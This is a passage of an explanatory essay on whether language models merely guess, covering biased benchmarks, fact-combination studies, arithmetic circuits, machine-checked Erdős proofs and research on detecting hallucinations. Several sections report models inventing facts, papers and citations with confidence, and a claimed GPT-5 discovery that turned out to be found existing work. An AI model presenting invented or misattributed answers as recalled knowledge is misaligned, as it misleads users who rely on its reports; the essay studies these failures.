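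The hints may have come from the way the test was made. *ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o wrote the questions, options and answers from radiologists' written reports, without the images. Nearly three quarters of the questions ask which finding is present or absent. Radiologists checked samples for accuracy and clinical relevance, but a question can pass those checks even if its right answer is worded differently from the wrong ones. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found such clues in inference data written by language models, and a classifier that had learned them from one model's writing also did well on another's. The super-guesser could learn GPT-4o's writing habits, and which findings are common, from 100,000 examples.

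The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls the study damning in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, and it does count against treating these scores as proof that models understand X-rays. But it also undermines premise 3 of the wording argument, because the super-guesser used regularities in the wording of new questions to answer them correctly. Mohammad Asadi told Tangermann, in *Frontier AI Models Are Doing Something Absolutely Bizarre*, that people underestimate "how much information could be hidden in a sentence or a question".

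This success does little to show that networks know things. If a hospital swapped two patients' X-rays, the super-guesser's answers would stay the same, because it gets all its information about either patient's lungs from the question. It has learned about the test and about patients in general. Its way of being right is the one that least resembles knowing what is wrong with a particular patient, though some people may want to call a well-founded guess knowledge.

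### Tests in which the wording gives nothing away

Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning a test by removing every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image. This removed about three quarters of the questions in each of the three tests in the table. With images, GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA fell from 61.5 per cent on the full test to 15.4 per cent on the remaining questions.

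That figure is below the 20 per cent expected from random guessing, which suggests the method is flawed. If three models each guessed at random among five options, at least one would be right on about 49 per cent of the questions (1 − 0.8³), so the cleaning discards many questions that contain no hint. It also keeps questions whose wording suggests a wrong answer. The researchers say the cleaned scores are useful only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

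A better approach is to keep the wording fixed and change the correct answer. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked identical yes-or-no questions about patients with and without a given finding. They averaged a system's accuracy on the two groups, so any system that ignores the X-ray scores about 50 per cent. MedGemma-27B-text, which received only the questions, scored 49.4 per cent. On a set of questions in which every finding was present, it had scored 91.8 per cent, mostly by answering "yes".

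The researchers also tested what happened when they swapped the X-rays. Four systems, one of them a classifier that sees only images, changed 48 to 60 per cent of their correct answers when the new X-ray called for the opposite answer. They changed 18 to 26 per cent when it called for the same one. These systems were using the image, though not reliably. The medical model LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" whatever it was shown. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86 and 82 per cent and the systems scored between 50 and 73 per cent, so the machines' apparent advantage over doctors disappeared on a test without the hints.

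Swapping the image matters because a single answer isn't enough to tell what the model relied on, even when it received the right image. In an example from *Detect Before You Leap* (2026), a model was asked where a large mass on a scan originated, so the wording already revealed that there was a mass. The model named the pituitary gland whether it was given the relevant scan, an unrelated picture or a blank one.

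The same method works for facts that a network is supposed to have stored. A tester can ask a model for many people's birthdays, changing only the name in each question, and put the same questions to a second model whose training text left those people out. The second model's accuracy shows how often birthdays can be guessed from names and general patterns. If the first model does much better, its weights must contain information about those people.

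## Which kinds of new question a trained network can answer

A network may still be able to answer a question that was missing from its training samples, by using what it learned in training or a document it can read when someone asks. Premise 3 of the wording argument implies that every network faced with a missing question is like a model asked for the birthdays of people it has never read about, which can use only hints in their names and general patterns. Researchers have tested several cases where the network had a better source for the answer, with very different results.

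### A known fact in new words

Allen-Zhu and Li examined the simplest case in an earlier study from the same series as their work on capacity. They used the same kind of biographies, this time for 100,000 invented people with six details each. The program drew birth dates at random from 67,200 possibilities (28 days, 12 months and 200 years), so a guess would almost never be right. The researchers trained small language models on everyone's biographies, then on questions and answers about half of the people. They then tested the models with questions about the other half, whose biographies the models had trained on but about whom they had seen no questions.

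When each person had one biography, with the sentences always in the same order, the models learned to recite the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7 per cent of the new questions. A model more than five times as large, which read each biography 1,350 times, also failed. Varying the text made far more difference than repeating it:

| Training text about each person | New questions answered correctly |
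|---|---|
| One biography, sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One biography, sentences in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five biographies in different words, sentences in a fixed order | 41% |
| The same sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five biographies in different words and different orders | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict a person's details from the model's internal vectors at different points in a biography. When the model had trained on one fixed biography per person, the classifiers could predict the employer only about 2 per cent of the time until the word just before the employer's name. The model had attached "Meta Platforms" to the whole run of preceding details, roughly "someone born on 2 October 1996 who studied communications at MIT", rather than to "Anya Briar Forger". A question that contains only her name doesn't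 supply those details. When the model had trained on five varied biographies per person, the classifiers could predict all six details almost perfectly as soon as it had read the name.

Mixing questions into the training text also helps. When the researchers did this from the start with questions about half of the people, the models correctly answered 86.6 per cent of questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person. In another experiment, giving some people varied biographies improved the answers about people who had only one. Models may therefore be able to answer questions about someone whose birthday appears only in an obituary, because the web contains varied text about many other people. But training repeated even the single biographies hundreds of times, so the study doesn't show what a model retains from one exposure.

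Premise 3 therefore fails for new wordings. However, the models trained on fixed biographies could continue a sentence that contained a fact but couldn't answer a question about that fact, much as a sceptic would expect.

### Stored facts in a new combination

Suppose a model has learned that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python and that Guido van Rossum created Python. "Who created Kevin's favourite programming language?" is a two-hop question. To answer it from stored facts, the model has to get from Kevin to Python and then from Python to van Rossum. Python is the "bridge" between the two facts, and the question doesn't mention it.

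If the model writes out its reasoning, the problem becomes much easier. It writes "Kevin's favourite language is Python", and those words become part of the prompt, so the next step is an ordinary question about Python. Similarly, to work out whether Darwin's or Einstein's birthday comes first in the year, the model can write 12 February and 14 March, and then it only has to compare the two dates. Without written reasoning, the network has to retrieve both facts within the computation that produces a single token.

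In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested models with and without written reasoning, using invented facts so that the models couldn't have seen the combined answers before. They made up 693 sets of facts of the form "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 sets, the training data also included the two-hop question, in the form "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", with its answer. For the other 243, it included only the separate facts. After training, four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, could recall the separate facts. They did well on the new two-hop questions when they reasoned in writing, but no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. In the two models that allowed a closer check, the correct city was no more probable than a random city from the other answers.

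One possible cause is the order in which the facts are stored across the layers. If the fact about Hay is in a lower layer than the fact about Russ, the model identifies Hay too late to use the fact about Hay. But if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by chance. Balesni and colleagues also forced the model to learn the first facts in lower layers and the second facts in higher ones, and it still failed.

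The models did better when the researchers taught them the facts differently. Llama 3 8B answered some two-hop questions immediately if the two facts had appeared in the same training document. It also sometimes succeeded when the first fact was invented and the second was real. For example, the researchers taught it that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that language. It recalled more than 99 per cent of the invented facts and about 65 per cent of the real ones, and it combined them correctly about 20 per cent of the time. No training document could have contained the combined answer, so the model must have put the two facts together.

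Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest a reason for this difference in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026). They trained an eight-layer network from scratch on artificial facts and on combinations of some of them. The network learned to answer new combinations, but only if the second fact had already been part of some combination during training. If it had seen the second fact only on its own, it failed no matter how long it was trained.

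When the network recalls a single fact, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only convert it into an output. The upper layers therefore don't learn to use a bridge to retrieve another fact. This would explain Balesni and colleagues' results, since ordinary text presumably mentions Scala's creator in many combinations, whereas Hay's birthplace had appeared only by itself. When Zhang and colleagues changed the network to pass its vectors through the same layers twice, it answered every type of combination.

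Another explanation is that training on a new fact may not update how the network represents the bridge, the intermediate answer that links two facts. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, taught models with 7 to 8 billion weights false facts about real people, such as a new country of citizenship, then asked two-hop questions, such as who is the head of state of the country the person is a citizen of. After ordinary training the models could state the new country, but they answered only about 30 per cent of the two-hop questions correctly, compared with 51 to 54 per cent on the same chains with the original facts. In most cases, the network's vector for the phrase "the country she is a citizen of" was still closer to the old country than to the new one.

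Shi then added a term to the training penalty that pulled that vector towards the one the model produces when it processes the new country's name in a plain sentence. Accuracy rose to between 62 and 71 per cent. This is one preprint about facts taught to a finished model, but it suggests that the failure comes largely from how training stores a fact, and that the model could already combine facts.

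It is harder to measure how often models combine facts they learned in ordinary training because, as Balesni and colleagues warn, a model that answers a real-world question correctly may have seen the combined answer on a web page. Researchers at Anthropic got around this problem in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) by intervening in a model while it answered. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku activated a representation of Texas before it answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced that representation with one for California, it answered "Sacramento". A model that had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin would not have switched to Sacramento. The researchers also found such a direct link operating alongside the route through Texas.

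### A fact that no document states

A network can also draw a conclusion from many training documents, none of which contains it. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model on distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code. A city about 340 kilometres from London, 880 from Berlin and 1,050 from Madrid has to be Paris. After training, the model could name Paris as the coded city without writing out any reasoning, and it could use this to answer other questions about the city. In another experiment, a model trained on the results of individual coin tosses could identify whether the coin was biased.

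A model can combine dozens of distances but not two facts about Russ and Hay, likely in part because the training itself combines the distances. The model already represents roughly how far Paris is from other cities, so treating the code as another name for Paris reduces the penalty on each of the new sentences. Nothing comparable in training rewards connecting Russ to Hay's birthplace. Combining facts through training is still unreliable, especially in smaller models and when the hidden pattern is complicated.

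These results show that training data can contain enough information to settle a question without stating the answer. No sentence linked the code to Paris, so searching the training text for the answer would have found nothing. Premise 3 implies that the network would have guessed.

### Facts that follow from a rule

A network can answer a new sum only if training has given it some procedure for adding. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out such a procedure from a network's weights. They trained a small transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs.

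At first the network memorised the training pairs and failed on the rest. After much more training, under a penalty that discouraged large weights, it got almost all of the other pairs right too. The researchers found that it had learned to treat numbers as angles. For a few whole numbers k, it represents an input a by the sine and cosine of 2πka/113. It then combines the two inputs, a and b, using a rule from school trigonometry:

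cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

This gives the network the cosine of the combined angle, and a matching rule gives the sine. It can then score every possible answer c:

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), summed over the chosen values of k

When c is the right answer, every cosine equals 1, so the score is at its maximum. With k = 1 alone, an answer off by one would score 0.998, too close to 1 for an imprecise network to tell the two answers apart. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.37. Adding the cosines for several values of k therefore leaves the right answer well ahead. The researchers confirmed this account by removing parts of the network's calculation and checking that its performance changed as predicted.

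*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that learned arithmetic along with much else, adds 36 and 59. One set of pathways estimates the sum as somewhere near 92. Another uses only the last digits and finds that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so a rough estimate and an exact last digit are enough to give 95. The last-digit pathway also became active in text that didn't look like arithmetic, such as a citation in which the year of publication could be calculated from the journal's volume number.

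This can be called an algorithm or an approximation, depending on which part one looks at. The clock method is an exact algorithm that the weights implement imprecisely, and the result is right because the correct answer scores clearly higher than the others. Claude's method combines an approximation with something close to a table of last digits. Children also memorise single-digit sums, and we don't conclude that they are guessing when they use those sums to add longer numbers.

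But the two-part method alone isn't enough to add longer numbers. For 14159 + 26535, an estimate within 1 per cent of the result leaves about 800 candidates, and about 80 of those end in 4. The network has to work out the middle digits, including any carries, to choose among them. Balesni and colleagues cite research showing that transformers do worse on tasks such as adding long numbers as the problems get more complex. A model that works through the digits in writing, or uses a calculator, avoids most of this difficulty.

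In a larger comparison of 24 tests, *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found that tests requiring mainly recall produce systematically different patterns of internal activity from those requiring mainly inference or calculation. They don't claim that these patterns cause the answers, and many of the tests require some recall and some inference or calculation.

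### Questions that take long reasoning

Unsolved problems in mathematics are the hardest test of premise 3, because nobody has written the answer down. But people can easily mistake a solved problem for an unsolved one. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found existing papers that solved them. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists the problems, had marked them "open" only because he didn't know of a solution.

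Models have since solved problems that really were open. For Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Bloom chose 68 problems he considered important and difficult from the 652 on his site that were still unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The model gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and has no internet access, only an offline collection of older mathematics papers and some software.

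OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, disproving one conjecture in 15 hours for $218 and proving another in 16 hours for $247. Four other leading models solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets and varying set-ups, Astra brought its total to five, and the attempts together cost more than $220,000.

Epoch AI gives no credit for just answering "true" or "false", which a guesser could get right on many of these problems, and random text has practically no chance of passing as a complete Lean proof. Checking does matter, but a checker can only select from what the model produces, and Astra disproved the first conjecture in all six of its attempts. This counts against the objection, which a defender of the wording argument might raise, that Astra made many guesses and the checker threw out the bad ones. Astra also could not have recalled the proofs. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath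 Erdős* (2026), no solution to any of the problems was known when the test was created, and none of the models evaluated by late October had a published training cutoff later than June 2026.

OpenAI has made much larger claims. On 6 October 2026 it released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results the company considered significant. Some of these results solved further problems from Epoch AI's list. By 29 October, people and models had solved 17 of the list's 68 problems.

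The evidence for these results is uneven. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a proof in Lean. Even for those, mathematicians have to check that the Lean statement matches the original problem. The rest depend on ordinary review, which takes much longer. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, and it revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. (Infobae says outside experts found the error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that its own audit did.)

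Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. Without them, nobody outside the company can tell how often the model succeeds. The release is therefore weaker evidence about reliability than Epoch AI's test, in which the failures are public.

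A few checked proofs are enough to refute premise 3 as a general claim. The samples did not contain the answers to the problems, but the model could draw on the definitions, theorems and methods it had learned. It may only have recombined known techniques, as human mathematicians often do, but a network that can recombine techniques into a valid proof is not guessing. Such success is still uncommon. Astra failed on 66 of the 68 problems in the official test, and the manuscripts with errors show that a model can write a plausible proof that is wrong.

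### Answers that enter through the prompt

Long reasoning helps with a theorem but not with a stranger's birthday. H(A|Q,W), the uncertainty about an answer that remains given the question and the weights, shows why. When a model reasons, it produces extra text, R. But R depends only on the question, the weights and the random choices involved in picking tokens, so it can't contain any new information about the answer:

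H(A|Q,W,R) = H(A|Q,W)

The answer to a question about a theorem is already determined by the question and can be derived from it by reasoning. The birthday question is missing 8.5 bits of the information needed to determine the answer, and reasoning can't supply them. A document D that states the date can, because somebody who knew the date wrote it, and H(A|Q,W,D) may then be close to zero.

A network can answer some questions only by reading information it did not get from training. DeVilling's chatbot could not have learned the current time in Tokyo from its training text, but it can give the time if a program puts a clock reading into the prompt. The network then has to find and read the fact instead of remembering it. GPT-5's supposed breakthroughs were a success of this kind, since it found papers that Bloom, an expert on the subject, had missed.

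A model may not use the facts it needs even when they are in the prompt. Balesni and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B the facts about one couple, mixed with facts about ten others, and asked it a two-hop question. It sometimes answered correctly without written reasoning, which it couldn't do after learning the facts separately in training. But Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, found that language models tend to guess at random when the prompt includes distracting statements. When they trained a three-layer network on such problems, it guessed among the possible answers for a long time, then abruptly reached 100 per cent accuracy once it had learned to ignore the distractions.

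The wording argument doesn't cover assistants that search the web or run other programs, which many people now use. Whether such an assistant's answer is right depends on the quality of the documents it finds and on whether the model reads them correctly.

### Arbitrary facts that nothing supplies

The last kind of question asks for an arbitrary fact that the training data doesn't contain or imply and that the model can't look up. Suppose Allen-Zhu and Li's program had generated biographies of another 100,000 people, and these were left out of the training data. A model would be expected to get only one or two of their birth dates right, whatever its size and however long it reasoned, because there are 67,200 equally likely dates. It could do better on where these people worked by answering "New York" for everyone, because many of the companies in the data have their headquarters there. But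 that would be knowledge about the companies, not about each person.

Here premise 3 is correct, and the model can only guess or decline to answer. But it is harder to be sure that a real fact belongs in this category than a fact about an invented person. If a stranger's friend posted on 5 March that the stranger had turned 40 the day before, the training data would imply the birthday even though no sentence stated it. The sceptic therefore has to show that the fact could not be worked out from the training data, not just that the question and its answer never appeared together.

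The wording argument makes nearly the same prediction for all of these questions, while the observed results differ widely:

| Kind of new question | Example | Prediction of the wording argument | What researchers have observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known fact in new words | Anya Forger's employer, after reading her biography | A guess | 96.6% correct after varied training text, 9.7% after one fixed text |
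| Stored facts in a new combination | The creator of Kevin's favourite programming language | A guess | Good results with written reasoning; without it, from chance level to about 70%, depending on how the model learned the facts |
| A rule-governed fact | 36 + 59 | A guess | Correct where the network has learned a procedure; long sums are harder without written steps |
| A question that takes long reasoning | An unsolved Erdős problem | A guess, which would almost never be a valid proof | A few machine-checked proofs and many failures |
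| A fact the model can look up | The time in Tokyo, with a clock reading in the prompt | None, because the prompt contains more than the question | Can be correct, but distracting text can reduce the model to guessing |
| An arbitrary fact that nothing supplies | The birthday of someone the training text never mentions | A guess | A guess or "I don't know" |

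## Whether models can tell what they know from what they make up

A language model that hasn't learned a stranger's birthday can decline to give one. To do this reliably, it has to treat the stranger differently from Einstein, whose birthday it has learned, because declining at random would lose right answers along with wrong ones. If nothing inside the model separates recalled answers from invented ones, it can say "I don't know" to the right questions only by luck. The claim that language models only hallucinate depends heavily on whether they can make this distinction.

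### Asking a model how sure it is

Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested two ways of getting a model to estimate whether it is right in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). In the first, a model proposed an answer and then judged whether it was true, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to "True". In the second, they trained the model to estimate its chance of being right before it answered. Larger models did fairly well at both. On new kinds of question, the trained estimates still helped to predict which answers would be right, but they were less well calibrated. For example, a model might estimate a 70 per cent chance of being right but be right much less often than that.

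These models are long obsolete, but their results already count against jcuenod's view that a language model has no "know" or "don't know". Kalai and colleagues cite the study as evidence that a model's replies and activations both help predict whether its answers are accurate.

### Asking the same question ten times

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues developed a method that doesn't require the model to rate itself, in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). A program asks the same question several times, say ten. A language model then groups the answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. The semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread over the groups:

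H = −Σ p(c) × log₂ p(c)

In the simplest version, p(c) is the share of answers that fall into group c.

Suppose the question is about Einstein's birthday, and the ten answers include "14 March", "March 14th" and "He was born on 14 March". The wording varies, but all ten answers mean the same thing, so the semantic entropy is zero. Now suppose that the ten answers about a stranger are 3 July four times, 15 June three times, 1 January twice and 20 October once:

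H = 0.4 × 1.32 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.1 × 3.32 ≈ 1.85 bits

A user can set a threshold and distrust any answer whose question scores above it. For this to work, the score only has to be higher for invented answers than for recalled ones. It doesn't measure how much information the model lacks, since a score computed from ten answers can't exceed log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, and specifying a birthday takes 8.5 bits.

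The method can't catch a mistake that a model makes every time, because the semantic entropy is then zero. Fowler's advice to repeat a question has the same limit. Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only errors that vary arbitrarily from one attempt to the next.

### Invented names and obscure ones

More recent models decline some questions, but not always the ones they should. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) put 350 short questions to several models. Some questions asked about real artworks by little-known artists in local galleries and real research papers with fewer than 50 citations. Others used the same wording to ask about artworks and papers that the researchers had made up.

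The models tended to decline questions about made-up items but invent answers about obscure real ones. They presumably lacked most of the details in both cases, so missing information doesn't explain the difference. Fan and colleagues suggest that a real item leaves some traces in the training data, which encourage the model to guess, while a made-up item leaves none. If so, a model is most likely to invent an answer when it has a little information about the subject.

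### A signal for familiar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for an internal sign of familiarity in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an item as known if a model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest.

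They then analysed the vector at the end of each name using a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary. Each direction in the dictionary is called a feature, and ideally it corresponds to something a person can recognise. The researchers scored every feature by how well it separated the two groups:

separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

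The best features were in the middle layers, and the same ones worked for all four kinds of item. One responded to known names such as "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another to unknown names such as "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The second feature was also more active on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

A feature could track familiarity without affecting the answer, so the researchers changed its strength and watched what the model did:

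new vector = old vector + α × feature direction

The chat version of the smallest Gemma 2 model normally declined some of 100 questions about unknown items. Strengthening the feature for unknown names made it decline nearly all of them, while altering the weights so that the model could no longer use that feature made it decline far fewer. Strengthening the unknown-name feature also made the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. When the researchers strengthened the feature for known names instead, the model invented facts about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist.

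This experiment comes very close to testing Scott Logic's claim that true and false outputs are causally indistinguishable, and the result counts against the claim. The model's internal activity differs between names it can recall facts about and names it can't, and that activity affects whether it answers. Ferrando and colleagues also found that the unknown-name feature interferes with recall by reducing later layers' attention to the name. In the account by Geva and colleagues, this attention step extracts the stored fact.

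The evidence has limits. The researchers added vectors about twice as long as the ones they altered, which pushed the model well outside its normal range. Effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers also admit that a model could be classed as knowing an item because it guessed two facts correctly.

### How declining works step by step

Researchers at Anthropic found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku and described it in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, part of the company's Transformer Circuits Thread. They gave the model the name Michael Batkin, which it didn't recognise. When they used it as a base model and asked it to complete "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it answered "Pickleball". When they asked it the same thing as an assistant, it apologised and said it could find no record of him. The researchers traced the difference to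 the following steps:

1. A conversation between a user and an assistant activates "can't answer" features, whatever the question is. These push the model towards an apology.
2. A name activates "unknown name" features by default, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. If the name is familiar, as Michael Jordan's is, features specific to that person activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the features in steps 1 and 2.
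4. With the apology suppressed, other pathways determine the answer. For Jordan, they lead to "basketball".

To check this account, the researchers activated the "known answer" features while the model processed the question about Batkin. The model then answered with an apparently random sport, such as chess, instead of an apology. When they suppressed those features for the question about Jordan, the model sometimes gave answers such as "Underspecified" instead of "basketball".

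Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes declining to answer as Claude's default, and says Claude answers when something overrides that default. A base model, by contrast, answers by default. But post-training may not have created the whole mechanism. Ferrando and colleagues found their features in the base version of Gemma 2, and the same features controlled refusals in the chat version. Post-training seems to have connected an existing signal to the decision to decline.

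### Familiar names with missing facts

The mechanism also explains a common kind of hallucination. When the Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. When they asked for a paper by their less well-known colleague Josh Batson, the model declined to name one.

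Karpathy's name activated some of the "known entity" and "known answer" features, though more weakly than Jordan's. The model recognised the name, which suppressed the apology, but it evidently couldn't recall one of his papers. It then gave a plausible answer based on knowing that he works on deep learning. When the researchers suppressed the "known" features strongly enough, the model declined this question too.

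So the signal is about the person rather than the particular fact. A model may have read a great deal about a minor politician without reading his birthday, and the familiar name could still make the model more likely to give a date. This would also explain Fan and colleagues' finding that models invent answers about obscure real items more often than about made-up ones.

Familiarity also does not guarantee that a stored association is true. In an Arabic example from *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. The post reports that steering the familiarity features still worked in this case. The report is informal, but we would expect this result if the features track recognition and not truth.

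The Anthropic researchers think they have identified only part of the mechanism. Activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity to have an interesting effect.

### Errors that look like recall

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that internal signals show whether a model is recalling something, not whether its answer is true. Their example is the sentence "Barack Obama was born in the city of". The training text often mentions Obama together with Chicago, so a model may complete the sentence with "Chicago" when the right answer is Honolulu. It is using a real association from its weights to answer the wrong question. (They also give "Obama studied in Chicago" as a correct use of the association,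 but he taught there and studied elsewhere.)

The researchers asked two open models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, to complete 12,293 sentences about facts from Wikidata. They blocked the models' attention to the subject's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They called an error an associated hallucination if it depended on the name more than the average correct answer did, and an unassociated one otherwise. Llama 3 made 8,787 errors, of which 16 per cent were associated.

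They tested several ways of telling errors from correct answers, using a score called AUROC. This is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct answer, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The results for Llama 3 were:

| What the detector used | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| The vector at the final token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
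| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| The vector at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| The probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| The subject's popularity on Wikipedia | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Detectors can therefore identify pure inventions quite well, but they do little better than chance on most associated errors. Cheang and colleagues report that methods that ask a question repeatedly and compare the answers also struggle with these errors. A strong association concentrates the model's probability on a few answers, whether they are right or wrong.

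The vectors may also explain why unassociated errors are easier to detect. When a model has learned little about the subject, the vector at the final token mostly reflects the form of the sentence, so these vectors are similar and a classifier can learn to recognise them. Correct answers and associated errors both add information about a particular subject, so their vectors vary much more and the two groups overlap.

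Associated errors resemble correct answers partly by definition, because the researchers selected these errors for their dependence on the subject's name. They acknowledge this, and found the same similarity when they altered other parts of the network. They didn't test large commercial models or ask the models to state their confidence, so the failure may be less complete in other settings.

The blind spot matters more for questions about popular subjects. For the least popular subjects, 94 per cent of Llama 3's answers were unassociated errors and 1 per cent were associated errors. For the most popular subjects, the figures were 34 and 14 per cent, so associated errors made up about 29 per cent of all errors. Users are probably least likely to check answers about these familiar subjects.

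More generally, a network can detect recall more easily than truth because recalling a stored association depends on the weights it uses to answer, while the truth of the answer also depends on the world. If the model learned an error from its training text, no internal signal of recall could reveal it.

### Whether detectors work on new data

Bowen Xu objects that detectors must themselves generalise to new cases, where they can fail. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann (2024) found evidence for this in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, where they tested classifiers that had learned to separate true statements from false ones by a model's activations. The classifiers often failed on negated versions of the statements. They had evidently learned something that correlated with truth in the training examples but not in the new ones.

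Other detectors do transfer. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained classifiers to tell whether a model took an answer from its weights or from a passage in the prompt. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the activation vector, h, by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b)

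Here w and b are numbers the classifier learns, and σ converts any total to a value between 0 and 1. The best classifiers, which combined several layers, were 92 to 99 per cent accurate on two sets of questions they hadn't been trained on. Classifiers given only the text did much worse on the original data, so the activations contained information that was missing from the wording.

This detector shows where an answer came from but not whether it is right. Brink and colleagues found that using the wrong source raised error rates by up to 70 per cent, but models still made mistakes when they used the right one. In an assistant that searches the web, such a detector could warn a user that the model hadn't used the document it was given, but it couldn't show whether a date the model drew from its weights was correct.

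Xu is therefore right that no detector can be guaranteed to catch every error, but detectors may still be useful. A detector for unfamiliar names only has to recognise a kind of internal activity that is similar for many names, so it can work without facts such as the birthdays of the people named. Ferrando and colleagues found such activity for players, films, songs and cities.

Models can also make errors despite having the right answer. Simhi and colleagues, who had found that a changed introduction could make models get familiar questions wrong, trained simple classifiers on the models' activations to distinguish these errors from errors of ignorance and from correct answers. The classifiers did well above chance on all three. A classifier trained on errors from one kind of introduction could also detect errors from another.

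Models differed in which questions they got wrong despite knowing the answer, so a detector works better if its developers train it on examples from the model it will monitor. When a model doesn't know the answer, the user has to consult another source, but an error made despite knowledge may disappear if the user asks again in a cleaner conversation.

### How often models invent things in practice

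Internal signals are useful only if models act on them. *HalluHard* tests this in conversations closer to ordinary use than a trivia quiz. Fan and colleagues prepared 950 opening questions about law, medical guidelines, research papers and programming. Another language model wrote a follow-up question after each of the first two answers, so each conversation had three turns. Except in programming, the models had to cite a source for each factual claim.

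An automated judge then looked up the sources and checked whether they existed and supported the claims. For programming, it checked whether each response used software packages or functions that don't exist. The researchers ran the models on 500 of the conversations to limit the cost. These are the hallucination rates for Claude Opus 4.5:

| Subject | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
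| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest average rate of any configuration. Without search, GPT-5.2 with reasoning did better than Claude Opus 4.5, at 53.8 per cent, but search only lowered its rate to 38.2 per cent.

These rates measure grounding. A claim counts as a hallucination if its source doesn't exist or doesn't support it, even if the claim is true, so a rate of 60 per cent doesn't mean that 60 per cent of the statements were false. On research questions without search, 38.6 per cent of Claude's claims had a faulty reference, but 83.9 per cent had content that the cited source didn't support. With search, these figures fell to 7.0 and 29.5 per cent. The judge agreed with two human annotators on 87.9 per cent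 of its decisions about content, so the exact rates are uncertain.

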